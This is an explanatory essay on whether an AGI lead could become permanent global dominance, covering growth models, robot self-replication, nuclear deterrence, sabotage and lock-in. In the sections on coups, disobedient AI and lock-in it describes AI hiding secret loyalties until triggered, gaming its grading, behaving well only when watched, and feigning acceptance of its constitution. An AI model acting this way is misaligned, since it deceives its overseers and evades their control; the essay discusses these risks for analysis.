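In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated whether AI that could do most or all human work would make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as it had over the past century, for a decade or more. Clancy gave this a 10 to 20 per cent chance and Besiroglu 65 per cent. Clancy pointed out that electricity, industrial chemistry and computers had transformed daily life while American growth stayed at about 2 per cent a year. In his example, machines take over half the tasks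 in research and the displaced researchers move to the other half, which makes research only twice as fast. Besiroglu thought AI was different because it could take over many kinds of work at once, and because investors would focus on the remaining bottlenecks.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a similar criticism of Jones and Tonetti. In their model, new ideas improve every task in a fixed pattern, whereas in practice people would concentrate on the tasks slowing everything else down. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers that could grow much faster than the human workforce. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, expects automation to come sooner and, mainly for that reason, forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040.

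Much of this disagreement is about timing. Jones and Tonetti also find that growth becomes explosive once machines can do everything, but they expect the last tasks to take a long time to automate.

### An economy that builds its own workers

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, asks how fast factories, machines and robots could make more of themselves with existing production methods once AI can do all the work. He uses official American tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on the equipment those industries own.

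In a simplified version with only one kind of equipment, if $100 worth can produce another $70 worth a year, after replacing what wears out, and the new equipment goes straight to work, the stock doubles in about a year. Binder gets roughly the same answer for the whole industrial economy. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it produces, and because there would be nobody to run extra factories. Robots would remove the labour limit at little cost. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks.

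The first doubling would take longer, because the United States makes too little of the machinery and metal that new factories need. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder estimates that energy output would take four to five years to double for the first time and about half as long to double again. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, he estimates that an economy redesigned around robots could double every four to eight months. Such an economy would have no offices, for example, and would use cheaper equipment that wore out sooner. Delays matter more at such speeds. By his simplest formula, a six-month wait for new equipment lengthens a 12-month doubling time to about 16 months, and a four-month doubling time to about seven.

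In response to the argument from weak links, Binder argues that if people still have to do one task in 20, those who used to do the other 19 can help with it, so output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Jones and Tonetti's estimate for cognitive work leaves out those displaced workers, which is one reason the gain they estimate is so small. Binder grants that people may still do the babysitting and singing, and that these may become relatively expensive, but this wouldn't stop factories from multiplying.

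Both sides could be right, because they measure different things. Agriculture was once about half of the American economy and is now a couple of per cent, even though a single machine can harvest 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Robots and steel might likewise become so cheap that they add little to measured GDP. But a country trying to dominate others may care more about how many drones it can build than about its GDP.

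Binder estimates that resource limits would slow this growth but not stop it. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years. Reinvesting only half of output would make the doubling time about 20 months. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder doubted that chip production would be the bottleneck but said he had not investigated it in detail.

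Binder also doubts that regulation could hold for long, since any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. But Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. This seems fair, since Binder calculates what would follow from full automation and says himself that current AI is not close to it. Full automation is an important condition because Trammell and Korinek conclude from a review of growth theory that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

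### What a head start would be worth

Binder's economy grows very fast but at a steady rate, so it would not by itself produce the widening gap in Davidson's equation. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start quadruples its output relative to its rivals, and the ratio then stays constant.

Suppose the United States started with a quarter of world output and had a two-year lead, during which its output doubled every year and output elsewhere stayed the same. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would rise from 25:75 to 100:75, giving the United States 57 per cent of the total. If its output doubled only once in those two years, the ratio would be 50:75 and its share 40 per cent, still less than the rest of the world combined. With a lead of seven months, about the gap between the best American and Chinese models in late 2026, even yearly doubling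 would raise the American share to only 33 per cent.

These figures assume that a country's lead in AI becomes an equal lead in robots. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could reach AGI after its rivals and still come out ahead in industry. A government that has many factories and can order them to convert to making robots might make up for a few months' delay in software.

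### Could a single company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson considers a company that starts by monopolising frontier AI. It might automate its research before anyone else, then protect its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging competitors. Because AI would eventually do far more thinking than people, the company would control nearly all the world's cognitive work.

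The company would still need factories, mines and machines. The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, so the company could not simply buy more than half of it. Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If that capital doubled every month, it would grow to $512 trillion by then (2⁹ = 512).

He thought such rapid doubling was unlikely immediately after AGI, when he expected a doubling to take about a year. He later decided to start from the end of the software intelligence explosion instead, when the company's AI would be far more capable, and so raised his estimate of the company's chances. With Binder's doubling times of four to eight months, passing $400 trillion would take about three to six years, during which the rest of the world would also be building robots.

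It would be easier for a company than for a country to refuse sales that would help others catch up, because a government has to restrain many competing firms. But the company would depend on suppliers such as ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait a few months and work with a competitor. Its government would also have strong reasons to intervene before it acquired that much industrial power. Davidson calls the scenario plausible but unlikely. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level, so no company had the clear lead that would be the first step.

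### The rest of the Sun's energy

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country could collect the rest and had enough raw materials to use it, it could in principle produce about a billion times as much as the world does now. Davidson suggests that a country could therefore outgrow everyone else by taking resources that nobody yet owns. This could also make a temporary lead last, because countries that later matched its technology would find most of the solar system already taken.

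A country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of the resources in space, in which case expanding there would leave its share unchanged. A small lead would win most of them only if the first arrival had some further advantage. Davidson thinks this is plausible but leaves the question open.

Self-copying machines could let a country with a small head start outgrow the rest. Suppose that two countries send out solar collectors that build more collectors, and that one starts six months before the other. If both fleets double every month, the leader will have 64 times as many collectors as its rival, or about 98 per cent of the total, when the free space runs out. If they double once a year, it will have only 59 per cent.

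Other countries would have good reason to object before the collectors multiplied, because the leader would end up strong enough to dominate them. Davidson suggests the leader might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty. They would need some way to enforce that promise once the leader was millions of times richer than they were.

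## Could the leader gain power over governments, and who would hold it?

Being far richer than other countries would not be enough to rule them. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times the economic output of North Korea, but they have little ability to make its government do anything it strongly opposes. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, gave this example in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. North Korea resisted them even before its first nuclear test in 2006, when it had China as an ally and artillery in range of Seoul. Nuclear weapons further limit how hard anyone can press a government, because a country that fears for its survival can threaten to use them. A leader in AI that wanted to control Russia or China would have to remove that threat or find a way around it.

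### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a technological lead can be decisive is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. Yet the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, according to *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors, stealth and similar technology. He expects superintelligence to bring a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

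If each year brought ten years of progress, the leader would need to be two to three years ahead to match the coalition's advantage. It would also have to be that far ahead after the speedup, the assumption Kokotajlo came to doubt.

The Gulf War is good evidence about battles between armies that have already built their weapons. The coalition's troops had trained with their weapons for years, but they still took more than five months to assemble in the Gulf, and their aircraft then bombed Iraq for over five weeks before the ground war began. The coalition also did not try to govern Iraq, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power until a second American invasion in 2003.

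Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably defeat those too. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile missiles, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage them, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He points to Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when Israel and its allies reported stopping 99 per cent of some 300 missiles and drones. But at that rate, about three of 300 nuclear warheads would get through, and each could destroy a city.

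### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways an attacker could remove it. The attacker could destroy every weapon at once in a "splendid first strike", disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or build missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survived its attack.

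Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that two occasionally collide. AI might help find them by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensors. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, but it could never count on finding all of them.

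Missiles on trucks look easier for AI to find, because the United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine. Even with worse AI than the attacker's, the country that owns the trucks can respond by hanging nets over roads, building decoys or driving faster.

An attacker also has very little room for error. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a country has six submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 106 is 0.99¹⁰⁶, or about one in three. To have a 95 per cent chance of complete success, the attacker would need a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each one. This calculation assumes that each strike succeeds or fails independently, but one type of decoy might fool the same sensors everywhere, and the attacker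 could not rehearse the operation to find out.

Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on command networks the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, and the hardest to assess. But countries build these networks with a lot of redundancy, and some bunkers lie 700 metres underground. Even cutting off a government may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system meant to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

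AI could also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who thinks AI may improve military deception enough to become a "fog of war machine".

Strategists disagree about whether an attacker must stop every retaliating warhead to gain an advantage. Suppose a country has 300 warheads, a first strike destroys 90 per cent of them, and missile defences stop 90 per cent of the remaining 30, so that three get through. The prevailing academic view is that no government would call that a victory. American policy has long assumed that there is a real difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and that being able to limit the damage makes American threats more believable. If that is right, AI could shift the balance of power well before anyone could destroy a rival's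 entire arsenal in a first strike. But a government that expected to lose even two cities would have a strong reason to compromise.

### If weapons became cheap

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale argues that the country with the best AI could afford several huge projects that threaten deterrence at once, including satellites and underwater drones to track submarines and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. He thinks the cost of such projects has protected deterrence more than physical limits have. He expects AI to do most of the intellectual work of designing and making weapons, which could make military hardware ten times cheaper for the leading country by the mid-2030s.

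Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, or how much one side must spend to cancel out a weapon the other side has added. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is a losing strategy. In his example, AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, so stopping missiles becomes cheaper than building them. But that is a hundredfold fall, and he forecasts a tenfold one. After a tenfold fall, the interceptor would cost the same as the missile, and the attacker could add decoys that cost much less than either.

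Even a tenfold fall in costs looks ambitious on the figures Pimpale cites for two American rocket companies. Research, development and administration make up about half to two thirds of their spending. If AI did all of that work for free, their costs would fall by a factor of two to three. The rest of the money goes on building and launching rockets, so a tenfold fall would require savings of 70 to 80 per cent there as well. Some of those savings may be possible. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may be worth only a few thousand, because the maker has to recover design and testing costs from a small number of sales. Pimpale also leaves out robots, which could make the physical work cheaper.

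The United States is already planning interceptors in space as part of its Golden Dome programme. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate that such a system would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors and cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars up front. If AI made the system ten times cheaper, the United States could easily pay for it. But Stein and colleagues think that Russia and China could get around it with countermeasures well within their reach, and cheaper interceptors alone would not solve that problem.

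### Designing a weapon and fielding it

*AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), shows how badly fast research could disrupt military planning. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines and expects to use them for decades. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century of progress at the old rate by 2040. The last submarine would not yet have gone on its first patrol, but the science of finding submarines would already be fifty years beyond the level expected when it retires.

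That concerns what scientists would know rather than the equipment a navy would have in service. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on "the assimilation process". Armed forces have to build new equipment, test it, train people to use it and rewrite their plans.

According to Winter-Levy, whether a disarming strike ever becomes possible depends on how fast the leader turns better AI into military advantage and how fast its rivals adapt. Suppose the leader needs three years to build a new network of ocean sensors. If a rival sees the construction after one year and needs another eighteen months to make its submarines safe, it will be ready six months before the network is. But if the leader only improves the software that analyses data it already collects, it might finish in three months without anyone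 noticing. The rival would then be vulnerable until it found out and responded.

Suppose the United States leads China in AI by seven months, about the gap in late 2026, and building the weapons takes three years. After seven months, China would have AI as good as the Americans had at the start, and it could use that AI to design its own weapons during the more than two years that remained. Aschenbrenner's scenario therefore needs a longer lead, much faster factories, or a way to win with software alone.

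### The American monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, an advance equal to thousands of years of earlier progress in explosives. But it had only 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, according to declassified official figures. Bombers would have had to carry them deep into the Soviet Union, while the Soviet army could have advanced into western Europe. The United States had 170 bombs by the end of 1949, but it no longer had a monopoly.

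American leaders also chose not to use their advantage. Winter-Levy says they did not think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

The United States could not make the Soviet Union obey either, even when no other country had the bomb. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and eventually give up its bombs, if other countries accepted inspections and no government could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union refused. In 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but it and its allies defeated the blockade by flying in food and coal for almost a year.

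In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can disable every other country's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage. The United States met the first half of that condition in 1945 because no other country had nuclear weapons. Yet it couldn't get the Soviet Union to accept inspectors. Disarming a rival's nuclear forces might therefore be necessary but not sufficient for world control.

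Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials often compare the arrival of superintelligence with that of the atomic bomb. The AI leader would have several advantages that the bomb did not give the United States. AGI could design better weapons and build the aircraft to carry them, so its owner might go from a few new weapons to thousands much faster than the United States did. AGI might also help its owner govern the people it threatens. The United States would have needed a vast army of inspectors and soldiers to make sure that no Soviet laboratory was working on nuclear weapons, whereas AI might be able to do much of the surveillance and, with robots, the policing.

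An AI leader might also be more willing to launch a disarming strike. Pimpale argues that very accurate missiles with small warheads could reduce the deaths from such a strike from millions to tens of thousands, which is similar to the death tolls of wars that governments have been willing to start.

In other ways the AI leader would be worse off than Truman. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and Russia and China could use theirs while the leader was still preparing. The United States also had four years before another country built a nuclear weapon, and the AI leader might have less time.

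According to a LawAI commentary, the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. If AGI disrupts deterrence, countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate, and everyone will be in danger no matter who is ahead.

### Would rivals sabotage the leading project?

One of those risks is attacking the AI project itself. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang predicted that states would threaten to do this. They called the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States would have reason to sabotage a rival's project because the rival could use superintelligence to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. If every state knew this, none would make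 an open bid for dominance. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) maintain that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes threats that escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on AI facilities and finally to wider hostilities. Starting with small attacks gives the other side a chance to back down.

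In the Cold War, each side deterred the other by promising to retaliate if attacked. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, so it needs to know how close the rival is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* identifies this as a critical weakness. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't detect a better algorithm. METR needed eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data to estimate the company's pace, and a foreign intelligence service would normally have much less information. Intelligence agencies have misjudged a rival's progress before. In September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet nuclear test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for it.

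Governments with good information might still not agree on what should trigger an attack. Progress in AI has been fairly smooth, with no obvious line between an ordinary project and a bid for dominance. Even Anthropic was slow to decide whether it had met its own threshold for accelerated research, so the Chinese government could hardly rely on that threshold as a trigger for an attack.

Whether the side that is behind has reason to attack depends on how suddenly it expects to lose. Pruet and colleagues compare two cases. If AI improves gradually, the follower can live with being behind and would lose by attacking. If a small lead soon becomes decisive, waiting may be worse than war. Suppose a government assigns a loss of 100 to domination by its rival and a loss of 30 to the conflict that sabotage would start. If sabotage would halve the chance of domination, it is worth attempting when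 that chance would otherwise exceed 60 per cent. If sabotage would remove the danger completely, the threshold falls to 30 per cent.

Sabotage may only delay the leader. If a leader seven months ahead loses three months to an attack, it is still four months ahead and now has good reason to move its work somewhere safer and attack the follower's projects in return.

Better protection for AI projects could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI-driven surveillance may make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that situation would be dangerously unstable. A government might hesitate to risk nuclear war over a training run, and its rival might count on that hesitation.

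Researchers at RAND have suggested less aggressive alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against new weapons its rivals might build with AI, without trying either to win the race or to slow it down. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* offers some support for this, concluding that nuclear states seem less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways when they are confident they could retaliate.

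Resilience works only if a country can survive being behind for a while, and it would not have that time if Aschenbrenner is right that a few months could be decisive. The criticisms of MAIM give more reason to doubt that it would prevent war than to expect a winner, because a botched attempt at sabotage could start a war that ruins both sides. To gain control, the leader would have to survive the whole period in which its rivals know they are losing but can still do it terrible harm.

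### A small group inside the leading country

A company or faction could take over a government from within, without having to defeat it from outside. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people, or even one person, might do this with AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, hacking and persuasion.

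Even dictators today need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A head of state whose army and civil service consisted of obedient AI systems would not need these people's consent. In a scenario from Forethought, a government hurriedly buys robot soldiers because of a foreign threat. The manufacturers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority. If the two conflict, some robots may follow an illegal order.

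The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might tell the AI systems doing its research to make the next generation loyal to him, and that generation could pass it on to its successors. Eventually the army might buy military AI that passed every safety test and then took part in a coup. Forethought notes that researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

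The third danger is that only a few people have access to the best AI. Forethought estimates that if AI were as computationally efficient as the human brain by 2030, a company might run 1 billion to 10 billion copies, each working about five times as many hours as a person. That would equal 5 billion to 50 billion workers, and a chief executive or government official might be able to direct the copies without anyone else knowing. A group with this access might not need to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other troops stayed out of the way.

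The first two dangers depend on governments and armies putting AI into positions that people hold now. The third could arise earlier. None of this has happened, and there is no record of anyone trying, so Forethought's argument rests mainly on what such AI could do. The argument applies even if several companies have similar AI, because an official could misuse the army's robots no matter which company built them. But a single dominant project would make the risk much higher.

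The leaders of a successful coup would control only one country and its nuclear weapons, and other nuclear powers could still deter them. Forethought thinks they might gain control of the rest of the world if their country was far ahead in AI. To do so, they would have to overcome the same obstacles as an elected government, though they might have fewer scruples because neither voters nor soldiers could restrain them.

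Some of the recommended safeguards resemble those in ordinary constitutions. Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. It wants developers to check their models for secret loyalties and to include rules against helping with coups in their contracts with governments.

### When the government wants control

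A dispute in 2026 showed how hard it can be to put such limits in a contract. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to national security. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation. Anthropic asked all the court's judges to reconsider, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

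The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for what the company had said. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

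Each side's position matches one of Forethought's worries. Anthropic wanted to limit what a government could order its AI to do, which would make it harder for a president to misuse the system. The Pentagon did not want to depend on a supplier that could change how a military system behaved, and a company with that power could in principle give the system a secret loyalty. Giving either side complete control removes one danger and makes the other worse, which is a reason to use several suppliers and outside checks, as Forethought proposes.

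The case is modest evidence about how far a state would go, because the government did not take over Anthropic and nobody expected the models involved to conquer anything. But a government that will fight in court over contract terms is unlikely to leave a developer alone if it believes the developer is about to gain power over the state. It could nationalise the company, as Bostrom expected, or demand the finished model.

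The state could arrest a company's executives and cut off its electricity only until the company's AI could defeat the police and the army. A developer that wanted to keep power for itself would therefore have to hide its progress or win over the officials who could stop it. A developer that told the government everything might build the first AGI but have somebody else decide how to use it.

### When the AI does not obey

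These people would hold power only if the AI did what they told it to. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's report of the event, *'Sock puppets'* (2026), the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

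A model trained this way might behave well whenever people are checking, because that earns high scores. Its developer would then have little reason to avoid giving it more work, including research on its successors. If its real aims differed from its developer's, it might not act on them until people could no longer shut it down.

Christiano's warning does not depend on a sudden jump, which he thought unlikely in 2018, because people could hand over power gradually, one useful system at a time. He did not put a number on "high" in the remark quoted by Forbes Australia. METR had agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research with Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but his warning is mainly about the next models.

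An AI that wanted to take over would face some of the same limits as a country. It would need chips, electricity and repairs, and it would depend on people for these until robots could provide them. But nuclear deterrence would protect people less well against an AI than against a foreign government, because the AI would have no cities to lose and its computers would be in the same countries as its victims. Governments might also have given it a role in running their armed forces.

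A human coup could make this outcome more likely. Forethought's report *AI-enabled coups* notes that people might seize power with the help of AI that only appears loyal, and rule until the AI removed them. A commenter discussing the report adds that the plotters would have to trust the AI with the seizure of power and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. The plotters would first replace the soldiers and officials who might have noticed that something was wrong.

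If the AI ends up in control, the slogan that the first AGI takes everything is true in the sense that one system may have gained a lead, kept it and turned it into power over every government. It may also be able to make that power permanent. Only the fourth premise fails, because the builder doesn't hold the power. The company that built the AI loses, as do the runner-up and both companies' countries.

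Someone can therefore think it quite likely that the first AGI will lead to permanent control by a single power, and quite unlikely that its builder will be that power. Suppose a reader gives such control a 30 per cent chance. If it happens, the reader thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the AI itself holds the power, a 30 per cent chance that a government or faction has taken it from the builder, and a 30 per cent chance that the builder keeps it. The builder's overall chance of winning is then 9 per cent, and the AI's is 12 per cent.

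An AI takeover could happen even if no developer were ahead. People could lose control if several companies trained their models in similar ways and all the models learned to exploit flaws in how they were graded.

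## Could one outcome be made permanent?

The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every god except Aten, the sun disc, and put up monuments with names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, Egyptians gradually went back to their old gods and demolished many of the monuments. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could let someone make changes like his permanent. If they are right, the last premise of the winner-take-all argument is at least possible.

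### Why past regimes ended

Foreign armies have ended many regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Foreigners can also weaken a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign rivals, but AGI would not automatically create such a government. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, thinks competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove, since governments with very advanced technology could still attack each other.

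Rulers also die, and their successors may want something different. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests a smaller effect. It estimates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. AGI could remove this source of change completely. An AI does not age, its owner can keep spare copies, and AI-driven medical research might stop people from ageing too.

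New technology can change which values and institutions do well. Farming led people to live in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism to spread. Such changes would end at technological maturity, when people have invented everything important that can be invented. A comment on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go* argues more simply that technological, economic and demographic change causes much of social change, so society will also change more slowly once these slow down. That may be true in the long run, but AGI might first produce centuries' worth of inventions in a few years. Finnveden and colleagues think an already dominant power could survive this, because no invention is likely to help a powerless group enough to overthrow the ruler.

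Values change from one generation to the next, and this change would slow if people stopped ageing or AI made most of the decisions. Hanson doubts that values would then stay fixed. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, he points out that people change their values within a single lifetime, and that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members and still change a great deal. He adds that software "consistently rots" even though it does not age.

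Revolts succeed when a regime's own soldiers and officials desert it, or when its opponents are stronger. Obedient AI soldiers would not desert, and AI makes it easier to catch rebels early. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a large fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance.

But AI could also make rulers less secure. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) builds on research into why rulers both need and fear their armies, and argues that AI makes the state more capable but leaves the ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. According to *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), an authoritarian state cannot threaten a machine into obeying, and automation will leave it with more citizens who are redundant and disaffected. These are serious problems for a ruler whose AI might be disloyal, but a ruler who could reliably build AI with the goals they wanted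 would not need to threaten it.

### Storing the goals

Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could use AGI to store a detailed statement of its goals for millions of years, carry out those goals faithfully, and prevent anyone or anything from stopping it.

Constitutions and scriptures have lasted for centuries because people could copy them unchanged, but nobody can ask their writers about problems they never considered, such as a moral problem created by a new technology. With AGI, an institution could also store a mind, perhaps a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that had discussed unusual cases at length with the founders. People could start it up centuries later and ask for its judgement.

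Computers occasionally make mistakes, for instance when a cosmic ray flips a bit from 0 to 1. In the online discussion of the paper, Finnveden calculated how many copies it would take to keep a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. He assumed that each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping per day, a rate for ordinary computer memory. He also assumed that once a day, the computer compares its copies of each bit and changes any that disagree with the majority.

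| Copies of each bit | After a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each bit has only a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | The petabyte contains a million or more errors |
| 5 | There is a 99.99% chance of no errors at all |

Extra copies help so much because an error becomes permanent only if the same bit flips in most of the copies on the same day. With three copies, the daily chance of this for any one bit is 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or less than one in a billion trillion.

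The institution would also need to keep the data in several places in case of fires and earthquakes. Finnveden supposed that each site has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing its data on any day, or about once every three years, and that the institution replaces the lost data within a day. The data then disappear for good only if all *n* sites fail on the same day, which has a probability of 0.001ⁿ a day.

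| Sites | Average time until all fail on the same day | Chance of keeping the data for a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | Practically zero |
| 2 | 2,700 years | Practically zero |
| 3 | 2.7 million years | Practically zero |
| 4 | 2.7 billion years | 69% |
| 5 | 2.7 trillion years | 99.96% |

Keeping five copies of each bit at each of five sites makes 25 copies. Finnveden thinks this would be cheap if the institution stored only a few crucial files this way, such as the minds of its main decision-makers.

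The calculation assumes that the sites fail independently, but a war or a shared software fault could destroy all five at once. If such a disaster happened once in a million years on average, the data would almost certainly be gone long before a billion years had passed. So copying can deal with accidents at individual sites, but the institution would still have to protect itself against worldwide catastrophes and deliberate attacks.

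### Getting AI to carry them out

Even if an institution's goals are stored perfectly, its AI may not follow them, because developers cannot yet reliably give an AI the goals they intend. This is known as the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think people could solve it with enough time and effort, and that a permanent institution would need to solve only a relatively easy version. Its AI would not have to be smarter than people, and if the institution banned competing AI, its own could be slow, expensive and exhaustively tested. The founders might also accept an AI that shared most of their values if the alternative was to trust many future generations of people.

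Even an AI that started with the right goals might drift away from them as it learned. The institution could regularly reset its AIs to a tested state. For an important decision, it could start an untouched copy of the original AI, give it only the information it needed, and ask it what to do. It could also ask many AIs with slightly different experiences and go with the majority. If each of nine AIs has a 10 per cent chance of having drifted, and they drift independently, the chance that most have drifted is about one in 1,100. But if they all drift for the same reason, perhaps because they have all heard the same persuasive argument, the chance is still 10 per cent.

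A disloyal AI might pass every test by waiting for a signal that its testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the AI whenever it receives an unprecedented input, and examining its internal computations for hidden intentions. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build AI that can be inspected this way. *Against Coercion* (2026) is more pessimistic about control, predicting that advanced AI will treat a constitution imposed in training as an outside constraint, pretend to believe in it, and look for ways around it.

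Replacing the AI with a better one adds another risk. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might guarantee that its AI would never help it trample on other countries. Each AI would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. If each new generation had a 99.9 per cent chance of inheriting the guarantee, the guarantee would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand generations. An institution could avoid this risk by never improving its AI. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society could stay the same for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up growth and new technology altogether.

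### Preventing disruption

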